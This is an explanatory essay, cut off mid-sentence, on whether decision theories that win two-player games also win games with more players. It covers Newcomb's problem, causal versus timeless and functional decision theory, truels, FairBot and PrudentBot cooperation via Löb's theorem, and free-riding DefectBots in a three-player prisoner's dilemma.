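# Should a decision theory that wins two-player games be expected to win games with more players?

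## The claim that rational agents should win

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. A particular decision theory is a rule for making that choice. Game theory covers cases where the result depends on what several agents choose at once. Philosophers have proposed several rival decision theories, which agree about nearly every ordinary choice. The arguments between them are therefore mostly about strange cases involving predictors, exact copies, or computer programs that can read each other.

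One way to settle such an argument is to look at results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summed this up in a 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, as "Rational agents should WIN." He wanted people to look first at which agents end up with the most money and work out from that what "reasonable" ought to mean, rather than follow the usual approach of starting with an idea of reasonable thinking and then asking how reasonable people fare.

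A year later, in *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), he wrote that he might have to stop using the slogan, because readers had taken it as a promise that anyone who called themselves a rationalist would succeed at everything without effort. He meant only that if a supposedly irrational agent predictably keeps beating you, you should reconsider what you are calling rational. A single lottery win proves nothing, as several readers argued in the comments, because an agent can only aim at the best expected result, and a good bet sometimes loses.

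### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky's example in both posts was a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Omega, the stock character of these thought experiments, is a perfectly reliable and honest predictor. It sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. It holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted you would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Omega has already made its prediction and left. You may take box B alone or both boxes.

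| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the option with the best causal effects. A CDT agent notes that nothing it does now can change what is in box B. If q is the probability that box B is full, taking only B is worth 1,000,000q dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this choice for the same reason in *On Functional Decision Theory*, though he grants that almost everyone who makes it leaves with $1,000.

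But q differs greatly between people who take one box and people who take two. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time. With that predictor, people who take only box B average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The two averages are equal when the predictor is 50.05% accurate, and one-boxers average more at any higher accuracy.

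Most specialists nevertheless take both boxes. According to the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. The debate continues in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026).

Yudkowsky's own answer was timeless decision theory (TDT). According to the LessWrong wiki's *Timeless decision theory*, he developed it in response to the view that rationality should be about winning. A TDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, those places are the agent's head and Omega's model of the agent. The output is the same in both, so box B is full if the procedure yields "only B" and empty if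 it yields "both". That leaves two cells of the table, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the agent takes only box B.

Logical dependence is the relation between two agents whose choices are correlated because they run, or reason about, the same procedure. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky explains it with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same multiplication. Once you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you therefore know what the Venus calculator shows, even before light could have travelled between them.

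This differs from ordinary correlation, as a case in Yudkowsky's (2010) *Timeless Decision Theory* shows. Suppose a gene makes people like chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects a little. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers as a group die far more often because most of them carry the gene. Evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing whatever would be the best news about oneself, seems to recommend against chewing. That looks like a mistake, since gum helps whether or not you have the gene. A TDT agent chews, because the gene doesn't run or predict anyone's reasoning and so doesn't depend on what that reasoning concludes.

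Even a CDT agent treats Newcomb's problem and the gum problem differently if it can bind itself beforehand. It would commit to taking one box before Omega makes the prediction, because the commitment would cause Omega to fill the box, but it has no reason to commit to avoiding gum. So a CDT agent does well at Newcomb's problem only if it has warning, while a TDT agent does well without it.

The standard reply is that Omega pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky's answer in the 2008 post became the first statement of a "fair" problem. He said that Omega rewards everyone who takes only box B, whatever their reasoning, whereas a being who paid only people who choose their options alphabetically would be rewarding a way of thinking. The 2010 paper builds a stronger claim on this. Suppose an agent, Gloria, knows which decision leads to which payoff, the list is the same for every agent, and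 she always makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. Then no other agent can systematically outperform her on such problems. This is true more or less by construction, so the claim depends entirely on the condition that the list is the same for everyone. That condition is easy to grant with one agent and a mechanical Omega, but harder when the payoffs depend on other players, who may treat different agents differently.

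### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest game with other players is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Nate Soares describes it as a trade of tokens in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014). Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has a token worth $100 to themselves and $200 to the other player, and must decide whether to give it away (cooperate) or keep it (defect).

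| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $200 each | $0 for you, $300 for the other |
| You keep | $300 for you, $0 for the other | $100 each |

The game is played only once, so neither player has a reputation to protect. Let p be the probability that the other player gives. Giving is then worth 200p dollars on average, and keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) = 200p + 100 dollars. Keeping is better by $100 for every value of p. A CDT agent therefore keeps its token in any such game where its move cannot cause the other player's, and two CDT agents leave with $100 each when they could have had $200 each if both had given.

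If the other player is an exact copy of you, it will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $200 each and $100 each. A CDT agent still keeps its token, because its choice does not *cause* the copy's choice. A TDT agent gives its token. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with a copy in place of the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares make the equivalence plain by setting the payoffs at $1,000,000 each if both players cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing.

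This does not make TDT agents generous. Soares says that anyone who meets a CDT player should keep the token, since that player will certainly keep theirs. The right choice depends on whether the players' choices are really linked, which people can seldom check but programs sometimes can. In a source-code game, the players are programs that can read each other's code before moving. A program can then look for logical dependence and base its move on what it finds.

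In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed one of TDT's close relatives, later called updateless decision theory (UDT). His agent knows its own source code and considers what would follow, throughout the world, if that code gave one output rather than another for a given input. It does this without first narrowing its attention to the situation it is in. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Someone who considers only what is still possible keeps the $100. A UDT agent pays, because across both outcomes a rule of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than a rule of refusing.

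Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would have the best results. The paper's term for logical dependence is "subjunctive dependence". Arbital's *Logical decision theories* groups TDT, UDT and FDT under the name logical decision theory (LDT). These theories differ in places, but in most of the games people argue about they can be treated as a single alternative to CDT.

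### What counts as winning

In games with other players, "winning" has at least three meanings, and the token trade is enough to distinguish them.

Yudkowsky used "win" to mean getting as much as you can by the standard of your own goals. He wrote in 2008 that someone who cares about other people should "win their happiness", which doesn't require anyone else to lose. Two copies that trade tokens both win in this sense, because each gets $200 and could otherwise have had only $100.

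People also use "win" to mean outscoring the other players, as in chess. In the token trade, a player who keeps its token never finishes behind its opponent, because it ends either $300 ahead or level at $100. A player who gives its token away can at best tie. So if the aim is to beat the other player, keeping the token is the right choice, even when it costs the player half of what it might have earned.

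Biologists would first take winning to mean making up a growing share of a population. Suppose agents leave offspring in proportion to what they earn, meet in random pairs, and cannot tell each other apart. If a fraction x of them are givers, a giver earns 200x dollars on average and a keeper earns 200x + 100, which is the CDT agent's calculation with x in place of p. Keepers therefore multiply faster at every value of x, and the givers' share shrinks. Yet in a population of only givers, each agent earns $200, while the keepers who replace them end up with $100 each. If agents met only their own kind, givers would multiply faster.

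Disputes about larger games, and some of the criticism of the slogan, depend largely on which of these a writer means. Pavel Panchekha, in *Rational Rationality*, accepts that rationality is winning in a one-person game but denies it where several people play, because winning there often means that other people act the way you want them to. He argues that in a world of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each person gains by switching to defection and everyone ends up worse off. He is right about strangers whose choices are independent, and an LDT agent would defect against them too. His argument does not apply to copies, whose choices are not independent. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, have the broader objection that one cannot choose between CDT, EDT and LDT simply by picking whichever wins.

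### The three-way duel

An older reason to be careful about moving from two players to three doesn't involve predictors or copies. D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams examined it at length in a 1997 article, "The Truel", which *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises. A truel is a duel between three people.

In one shooting game, chance picks who shoots at each turn until only one player is left. If two players hit with probabilities a and b, the first survives with probability a/(a + b), so the better shot is always the favourite. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* uses three players, called Ann, Ben and Cat here. Ann never misses, Ben hits 80% of the time, and Cat hits 50%. In a duel, Ann would beat Ben 56% of the time and Cat 67%, and Ben would beat Cat 62% of the time.

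With all three on the field, each has to pick a target. You want your next opponent to be as weak as possible, so you aim at the stronger of the other two. Ann aims at Ben. Ben and Cat both aim at Ann. Since each is equally likely to be picked to shoot, the chances of being the first to score a hit stand in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.5. Ben is therefore the first to fall with probability 1/2.3, or 43.5%, and Ann with probability 1.3/2.3, or 56.5%. Nobody shoots at Cat until one of the others is gone. The rest is duels:

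- Ann survives if Ben falls first and she then beats Cat: 0.435 × 0.667 = 29.0%.
- Ben survives if Ann falls first and he then beats Cat: 0.565 × 0.615 = 34.8%.
- Cat survives if she wins whichever duel she ends up in: 0.435 × 0.333 + 0.565 × 0.385 = 36.2%.

The order of survival is the exact reverse of the order of skill, so being better in every pair has not carried over to the three-player game. Ann has made no mistake. Her chance of survival would drop to 24.2% if she aimed at Cat instead, and neither of the others can gain by switching targets either. She does as well as she can by her own goals and still comes last, because the others choose their targets well. If all three picked targets at random, survival would be proportional to accuracy and Ann would be the favourite at 43.5%.

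The truel is only partly analogous to decision theory, because Ann's shooting accuracy is an ability and a decision theory is a way of choosing. It is therefore not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's slogan, but it does show that a player who beats each rival alone may not do best when they all play together.

The reversal also depends on the players' accuracies and on the rules. In Kilgour and Brams's sample problem, the players fire in a fixed order: Arnold, who hits 30% of the time, then Bert, who never misses, then Charlie, who hits 50%. Arnold's best move is to fire into the air. Bert then shoots Charlie, Arnold gets one shot at Bert, and Bert, the best marksman, survives with probability 70%. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* constructs another equilibrium that favours the strongest player, for a firing order in which the two better shots go before the weakest. Under Amengual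 and Toral's random order, too, the best shot is the favourite for most combinations of accuracies, and in a league where every possible trio plays, the most accurate players win most often. Still, Kilgour and Brams list "the weakness of being the best marksman" among the findings that hold up well when the rules change, and Archetti (2011), in the journal *Evolution*, applied the "survival of the weakest" to population biology. Extra players make things worse for the best shot, because when N people play and each aims at the strongest opponent, the other N − 1 all aim at the best shot.

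## Two players who read each other's source code

In a source-code game, an agent can cooperate with its own kind without being exploited by others. With two players, this makes the claim that rational agents should win look right. The idea is older than TDT. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which computer programs each play every other program once. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Players cannot recognise each other as individuals, so they have no reputations, but each receives the opponent's program as data before it moves.

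### A program that cooperates with its copies

Howard proposed a program, later called CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If five CliqueBots enter the tournament with five DefectBots, each DefectBot plays nine games of mutual defection and finishes with 9 points. Each CliqueBot gets 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 point from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

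Such a program can't simply contain a full copy of itself to compare with the opponent's code, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this by writing the instructions twice, first as code and then as quoted text. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's code matches the quoted text, and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. His BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a final "END" line.

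One might object that two copies of a program are really a single player, so they never face a dilemma. Howard replied that the programs needn't match everywhere. A more elaborate version could compare only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, and the two programs could differ in everything else.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) generalizes the idea by treating the programmers as the players, each choosing which program to submit. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither programmer could do better by submitting a different one, given what the other has submitted. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, because if you replace yours with anything else, the other CliqueBot defects and you get at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is less than you had. Two DefectBots also form one, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't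 guarantee it.

Programmers can accept all this without giving up CDT. Submitting a different program causes the opponent's program to behave differently, so a programmer who reasons causally and expects to meet a CliqueBot will submit a CliqueBot. An agent that applies CDT inside the game, when it can no longer change its own code, does worse, as it does in Newcomb's problem when it gets no advance warning. It is in effect a DefectBot, because it defects against everyone and every opponent can read this in its code.

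Howard himself pointed out a serious weakness in CliqueBot. If you add a few spaces to one line of the program, and to the data line that repeats it, you get a new CliqueBot that defects against the old one. R. Preston McAfee independently had the same idea in an unpublished 1984 article, but he wrote his program as a formula of mathematical logic. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's program and McAfee's would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but it could include only variants that somebody had thought of beforehand.

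An obvious alternative is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, discuss a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying the result. Two of these programs always end up cooperating, because eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without running another, and every program above it copies that move. If the probability is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The drawback is that the program also cooperates with a DefectBot 5% of the time.

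### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of simulating the opponent. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects if there isn't. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code statements about programs as statements about numbers, so PA can prove things about what a program will do. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot is "unexploitable", meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

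What two FairBots do to each other is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other is in the same position. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

> If PA can prove "if PA can prove S, then S is true", then PA can prove S.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA can prove S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because PA is reliable, so one might expect it to prove that sentence for every S. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that when S is a contradiction, the sentence amounts to saying that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove a contradiction.

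Now take two FairBots that different people have written in different languages, and let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose PA can prove S. Then it can prove separately that FairBot 1 cooperates and that FairBot 2 cooperates.
2. FairBot 1 is searching for a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates. It finds one, so it cooperates. FairBot 2 cooperates for the matching reason.
3. So if PA can prove S, then S is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and PA can carry out the reasoning itself. PA therefore proves "if PA can prove S, then S is true".
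4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. Both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that programs could cooperate in this way. His draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) uses a slightly different program, which looks for a proof that it and its opponent will make the same move. Neither version depends on how the code is written. A FairBot in BASIC cooperates with a FairBot written as a logical formula, and two FairBots can even use different axiom systems, within limits.

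Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. A bounded FairBot looks only at proofs up to a certain length, and two of them still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists finding the required limit as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies the bounded result with Lean, a program that checks proofs. The paper proves what the bots would do because running their searches would take far too long.

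The result depends on which outcome the program looks for. Duclaux and colleagues also study CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than FairBot. The programs' code doesn't mention payoffs, so you can swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the argument above to show that each CupodBot finds a proof that the other defects. The same swap shows that a bounded FairBot and a CupodBot must make opposite moves against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This result settled a question that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022.

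### PrudentBot

LaVictoire and colleagues' one complaint about FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it gains nothing by doing so because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. An opponent that cooperates with everybody fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

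For the DefectBot test, PrudentBot needs PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, for example, one has to show that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA alone can't show this, because it would prove everything if it were inconsistent, and it can't rule out its own inconsistency. The extra assumption makes the proof possible. A PrudentBot that used plain PA for both tests wouldn't even cooperate with itself.

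When PrudentBot meets FairBot, FairBot passes the DefectBot test, so each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Since the same condition applies between two FairBots, the same argument from Löb's theorem shows that both proofs exist.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | exploits it | both cooperate | exploits it |
| DefectBot | both defect | both defect | both defect |
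| An exact copy of itself | both cooperate | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| Its own rule in different code | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| FairBot | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

Some people find it distasteful to exploit CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues reply that we do it all the time. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, and "cooperating" would mean going out and infecting your friends in return for the virus not mutating. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to do that. The example works because nobody cares about the welfare of viruses. If you did care about your opponent, the payoffs would change and you might no longer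 be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which agents take over a population

A TDT agent should behave much like PrudentBot in these games, cooperating with other TDT agents and defecting against CooperateBots and DefectBots. *Decision Theory Paradox*, a 2011 post by the LessWrong user orthonormal, begins with the claim that TDT would wipe out both CooperateBot and DefectBot in an evolutionary contest where pairs of agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and can read each other's code. According to the post, TDT "beats or ties any other decision theory" in this contest. The post then moves on to games with three players.

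The claim about pairs is easy to check with the post's three-player payoffs. Omega picks two agents at random, shows each the other's source code, and asks each to cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates gives the other agent 3 children, and an agent that defects gives itself 2. Children have the same decision theory as their parent.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 children each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
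| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 2 children each |

An agent's fertility is the expected number of children it leaves each time Omega picks it. Suppose that a fraction p of a large population are TDT agents and the rest are DefectBots. A TDT agent meets another TDT agent with probability p, and each leaves 3 children. Otherwise it meets a DefectBot, both defect, and each leaves 2. Its fertility is therefore 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. A DefectBot leaves 2 children whoever it meets. So for any starting value of p above zero, the TDT agents have higher fertility and take over.

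TDT agents spread slowly at first, because they hardly ever meet each other while they are rare. If every agent plays once per generation and its children then replace it, TDT agents that start at 1% of the population need about 210 generations to reach half, and only 14 more to reach 99%.

CooperateBots do even worse against TDT than DefectBots do. A TDT agent leaves 5 children when it meets a CooperateBot, so its fertility is 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p. A CooperateBot leaves 3 children when it meets another CooperateBot and none when it meets a TDT agent, so its fertility is 3 − 3p.

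A CliqueBot defects against a TDT agent, which predicts this and defects too, so each leaves 2 children. When two agents of the same type meet, each leaves 3. TDT agents again have a fertility of 2 + p, but CliqueBots have a fertility of 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p.

| The rest of the population | TDT fertility | Fertility of the rest | Which type takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBots | 2 + p | 2 | TDT, from any start |
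| CooperateBots | 5 − 2p | 3 − 3p | TDT, from any start |
| CliqueBots | 2 + p | 3 − p | whichever type starts as the majority |

The two fertilities are equal when p is one half. If TDT agents are 60% of the population, they average 2.6 children and CliqueBots average 2.4, so the majority grows. If TDT agents are 40%, they average 2.4 and CliqueBots average 2.6. The more numerous of these two types still beats the other when DefectBots are added.

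A footnote to the post explains what orthonormal meant by "beats or ties". Some decision theories crush TDT if they start as the majority and lose to it just as badly if they start as the minority. Orthonormal calls this a tie because neither side has an advantage apart from numbers. A commenter pointed out that no program could do better than this against everybody. For example, two kinds of CliqueBot might differ by a single character. Each kind cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and no program can be an exact copy of both, so no program can get cooperation both in a population of the first kind and in a population of the second.

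So TDT has no advantage over CliqueBot in this calculation. CliqueBots also take over a population of DefectBots from any starting share, for the same reason that TDT agents do. The argument for a more flexible agent is that real populations vary. If there were ten equally common versions of CliqueBot, each would cooperate with only a tenth of the others and leave 2.1 children on average. Ten versions of FairBot would all cooperate with each other and leave 3 children each.

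The footnote also warns that in a population with three or more decision theories, an agent could base its choice on how its opponent treats a third type, and the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable.

Populations of FairBots may also fail to stay cooperative. In the LessWrong post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire announced the work and explained that FairBot and PrudentBot grew out of attempts on the site to formalise decision theories. A commenter argued that evolution could undo the cooperation. Among FairBots, a CooperateBot leaves as many children as anyone else, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. DefectBots then have somebody to exploit. With the payoffs above, if a fraction f of the population are FairBots and the rest are CooperateBots, everyone averages 3 children, but a new DefectBot averages 2f + 5(1 − f) = 5 − 3f, which is more than 3 once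 f drops below two thirds. PrudentBots would keep CooperateBots out, but FairBots could gradually replace the PrudentBots, since the two types do equally well together. The commenter expected such populations to end up full of DefectBots, unless they happened to reach a clique first.

As DefectBots spread, the CooperateBots they exploit disappear, and any surviving FairBots then outbreed the DefectBots, just as TDT agents would. The DefectBots win only if the FairBots die out by chance before this happens, which is more likely in a small population.

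Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population with eight kinds of program, including bounded FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots. Each kind grew if it earned more than average. Every run from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation, usually with bounded FairBots alongside CooperateBots and one other trusting program. The model leaves out mutation and chance, so it doesn't test the argument about drift. But it suggests how much drift a population could withstand, because bounded FairBot made up at least a ninth of the mix in every fully cooperative equilibrium that the researchers found.

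### Whether anyone has specified TDT

The calculations for TDT agents assume that the agents behave as their supporters claim. A reader of *Decision Theory Paradox* asked when anyone had proved this. Vladimir Nesov, one of several people orthonormal had named as experts on decision theory, replied that he doubted it. He thought TDT was too loosely specified for the claim to follow. He also expected a good version of TDT to sometimes hold out for a different bargain instead of simply cooperating with other TDT agents.

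Suppose that one agent always cooperates and the other defects 30% of the time. The agent that sometimes defects averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 children, and the other averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Both do better than they would by mutual defection, so an agent in a strong enough position might insist on this deal. Agents that read each other's source code can still end up with it. Tennenholtz proved that some program equilibrium achieves any result that the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least as much as the other could hold it down to. That minimum is 2 children here, so an equilibrium can give the agents 3.6 and 2.1, just as it can give them 3 each. But if both agents insist on 3.6, they both defect and get 2 each.

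Orthonormal replied that in the simplest case, two agents that run equivalent versions of TDT should cooperate even if they have different goals. Nesov asked what "equivalent" meant and how the agents could tell whether they were. He accepted that the problem doesn't arise in the post itself, because the TDT agents there are alike and the game treats them all the same way. But in that case, he argued, Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality" from the 1980s is enough, since it extends the argument about exact copies to any two equally rational players in the same position. Another commenter thought this comparison unfair to TDT. The commenter said it would be a great advance if TDT was an actual algorithm to which Hofstadter's argument applied, then asked whether TDT was such an algorithm.

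FairBot and PrudentBot answer part of the objection. Both are completely specified, and LaVictoire and colleagues proved that they cooperate with each other. The two programs are different, so the proof goes beyond Hofstadter's argument from symmetry. It also gives a precise meaning to logical dependence between different programs, because each one's move depends on what Peano arithmetic can prove about the other's.

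FairBot and PrudentBot are not TDT agents, however. Each is a fixed rule for a single game and does not depend on the payoffs, whereas a decision theory is meant to work out the right move from the payoffs in any game. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a longer version of the same research, considers games where several outcomes would suit both players. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn such a game into a bargaining problem without solving it, so this work does not affect Nesov's point about bargaining.

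Barasz and colleagues also show that no program can be best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. One of their examples is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot gets 2 children against TrollBot, and CooperateBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues don't expect TrollBots to turn up in practice, but they hadn't found a satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes such opponents.

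LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Real agents seldom have perfect access to each other's code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. Barasz and colleagues thought that larger groups would be harder still. They found it easy to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate after reading each other's code, but less easy to imagine three agreeing on how to divide a prize when they lose it unless a majority accepts the split.

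## Three players who read each other's source code

With three players, TDT agents can no longer drive out DefectBots, and CliqueBots drive out both. Orthonormal's 2011 post presented this as a paradox, because the three-player game keeps everything that helped TDT agents in pairs. The agents still read each other's source code, they still play only once, and Omega still applies the same rules to everybody. (Orthonormal is Patrick LaVictoire, who later worked on FairBot and PrudentBot.)

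Omega picks three agents at random from a large population, gives each the source code of the other two, and privately asks each whether it cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates gives 3 children to each of the other two and none to itself. An agent that defects gives itself 2 children and the others none. The children join the population, but their parents don't return to it.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gives an agent 2 more children whatever the others do, but each agent has 6 children if all three cooperate and only 2 if all three defect. As in the two-player game, a CDT agent is in effect a DefectBot.

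Orthonormal ruled out other reasons to cooperate. Omega wipes the agents' memories, so they can't reward or punish past behaviour, and makes sure nobody has hidden messages in the code. Each agent cares only about how many children it has, not about its relatives or other agents with the same decision theory. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can also assume that every agent plays once per generation, before any of the new children join in, so an agent's choice can't affect whom it meets.

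### Why TDT agents cooperate beside a DefectBot

All the TDT agents in a trio run the same procedure and face the same situation, so they all make the same move. Each therefore compares what it gets if they all cooperate with what it gets if they all defect.

- Beside two DefectBots, it leaves no children if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. It defects.
- Beside one TDT agent and one DefectBot, it leaves 3 children if both TDT agents cooperate and 2 if both defect. It cooperates.
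- Beside two other TDT agents, it leaves 6 children if all three cooperate and 2 if all three defect. It cooperates.

A TDT agent cooperates exactly when at least one of the other two players is a TDT agent. A DefectBot that meets two TDT agents gets 3 children from each of them and 2 from its own defection, for a total of 8. No TDT agent in this population has more than 6 children.

| Trio | Each TDT agent leaves | Each DefectBot leaves |
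|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | – |
| Two TDT agents, one DefectBot | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, two DefectBots | 2 | 2 |
| Three DefectBots | – | 2 |

The TDT agents know that the third player is a DefectBot because they have read its code. But refusing to cooperate would leave each of them with one fewer child, and it wouldn't change what the DefectBot does. In a pair, a TDT agent can cooperate with another TDT agent and give a DefectBot nothing, because it never meets both at once. In a trio it may meet both, and if it cooperates, both receive children, because the rules don't let it leave the DefectBot out. The DefectBot becomes a free rider, a player who gains from the cooperation of others without contributing.

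### The balance at half and half

Let p be the share of TDT agents in a large population, and let the rest be DefectBots. An agent's two companions are both TDT agents with probability p², one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and both DefectBots with probability (1 − p)². A TDT agent's fertility is therefore

6p² + 3 × 2p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 2p + 2p².

A DefectBot leaves 8 children when both companions are TDT agents and 2 otherwise, so its fertility is

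8p² + 2(1 − p²) = 2 + 6p².

TDT agents are ahead by 2p − 4p², or 2p(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above. The minority type does better, so any mixed population moves towards equal numbers of the two types and stays there.

Suppose a trio has one empty seat, which either a TDT agent or a DefectBot could fill. If the other two players are DefectBots, either newcomer leaves 2 children. If they are a TDT agent and a DefectBot, a TDT newcomer leaves 3 children and a DefectBot leaves 2, because the TDT agent already there won't cooperate alone. If they are both TDT agents, they cooperate whoever takes the seat, so a TDT newcomer leaves 6 children and a DefectBot leaves 8. A TDT newcomer is therefore 1 child ahead in the mixed case and 2 behind in the last case. At p = 1/2 the mixed case is twice as common as the last, so the two types leave the same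 number of children on average.

Orthonormal's answer key reaches the same balance by counting trios instead of agents. With equal numbers of each type, a trio contains 0, 1, 2 or 3 TDT agents with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

| TDT agents in the trio | Probability | TDT children | DefectBot children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 18 | 0 |

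Each type averages 5.25 children per trio. A trio contains 1.5 agents of each type on average, so this is 3.5 children per agent, the same value both fertility formulas give at p = 1/2.

The post says that TDT agents who share the population with DefectBots reproduce at less than 30% of the rate they would have alone. This compares the 5.25 TDT children per mixed trio with the 18 children of an all-TDT trio. The comparison is correct for trios, but part of the drop occurs because there are only half as many TDT agents to reproduce. Each TDT agent leaves 3.5 children instead of 6, or 58% as many, so the DefectBots do real harm, but less to each agent than one might infer from the 30% figure.

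DefectBots also invade much faster than TDT agents do. TDT agents that start at 1% of the population need about 120 generations to reach 40%, since they can gain only by meeting each other. DefectBots that start at 1% reach 40% in 21 generations. Almost every trio they join contains two TDT agents, so they average nearly 7.9 children while the TDT agents average 5.9.

Orthonormal thought this should already trouble anyone who believes that rational agents win, and that TDT "should beat the socks off of DefectBots in any fair fight". Measured by population share, the TDT agents only draw. But if each TDT agent aims to have as many children as it can, none of them has made a mistake, because in every possible trio the other choice would have left it with fewer.

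### A slightly worse reward that helps the cooperators

The even split depends on the payoffs. Suppose that cooperating gives c children to each of the other two players, and defecting gives d children to oneself, with d smaller than c. TDT agents make the same choices as before, and the fertilities become

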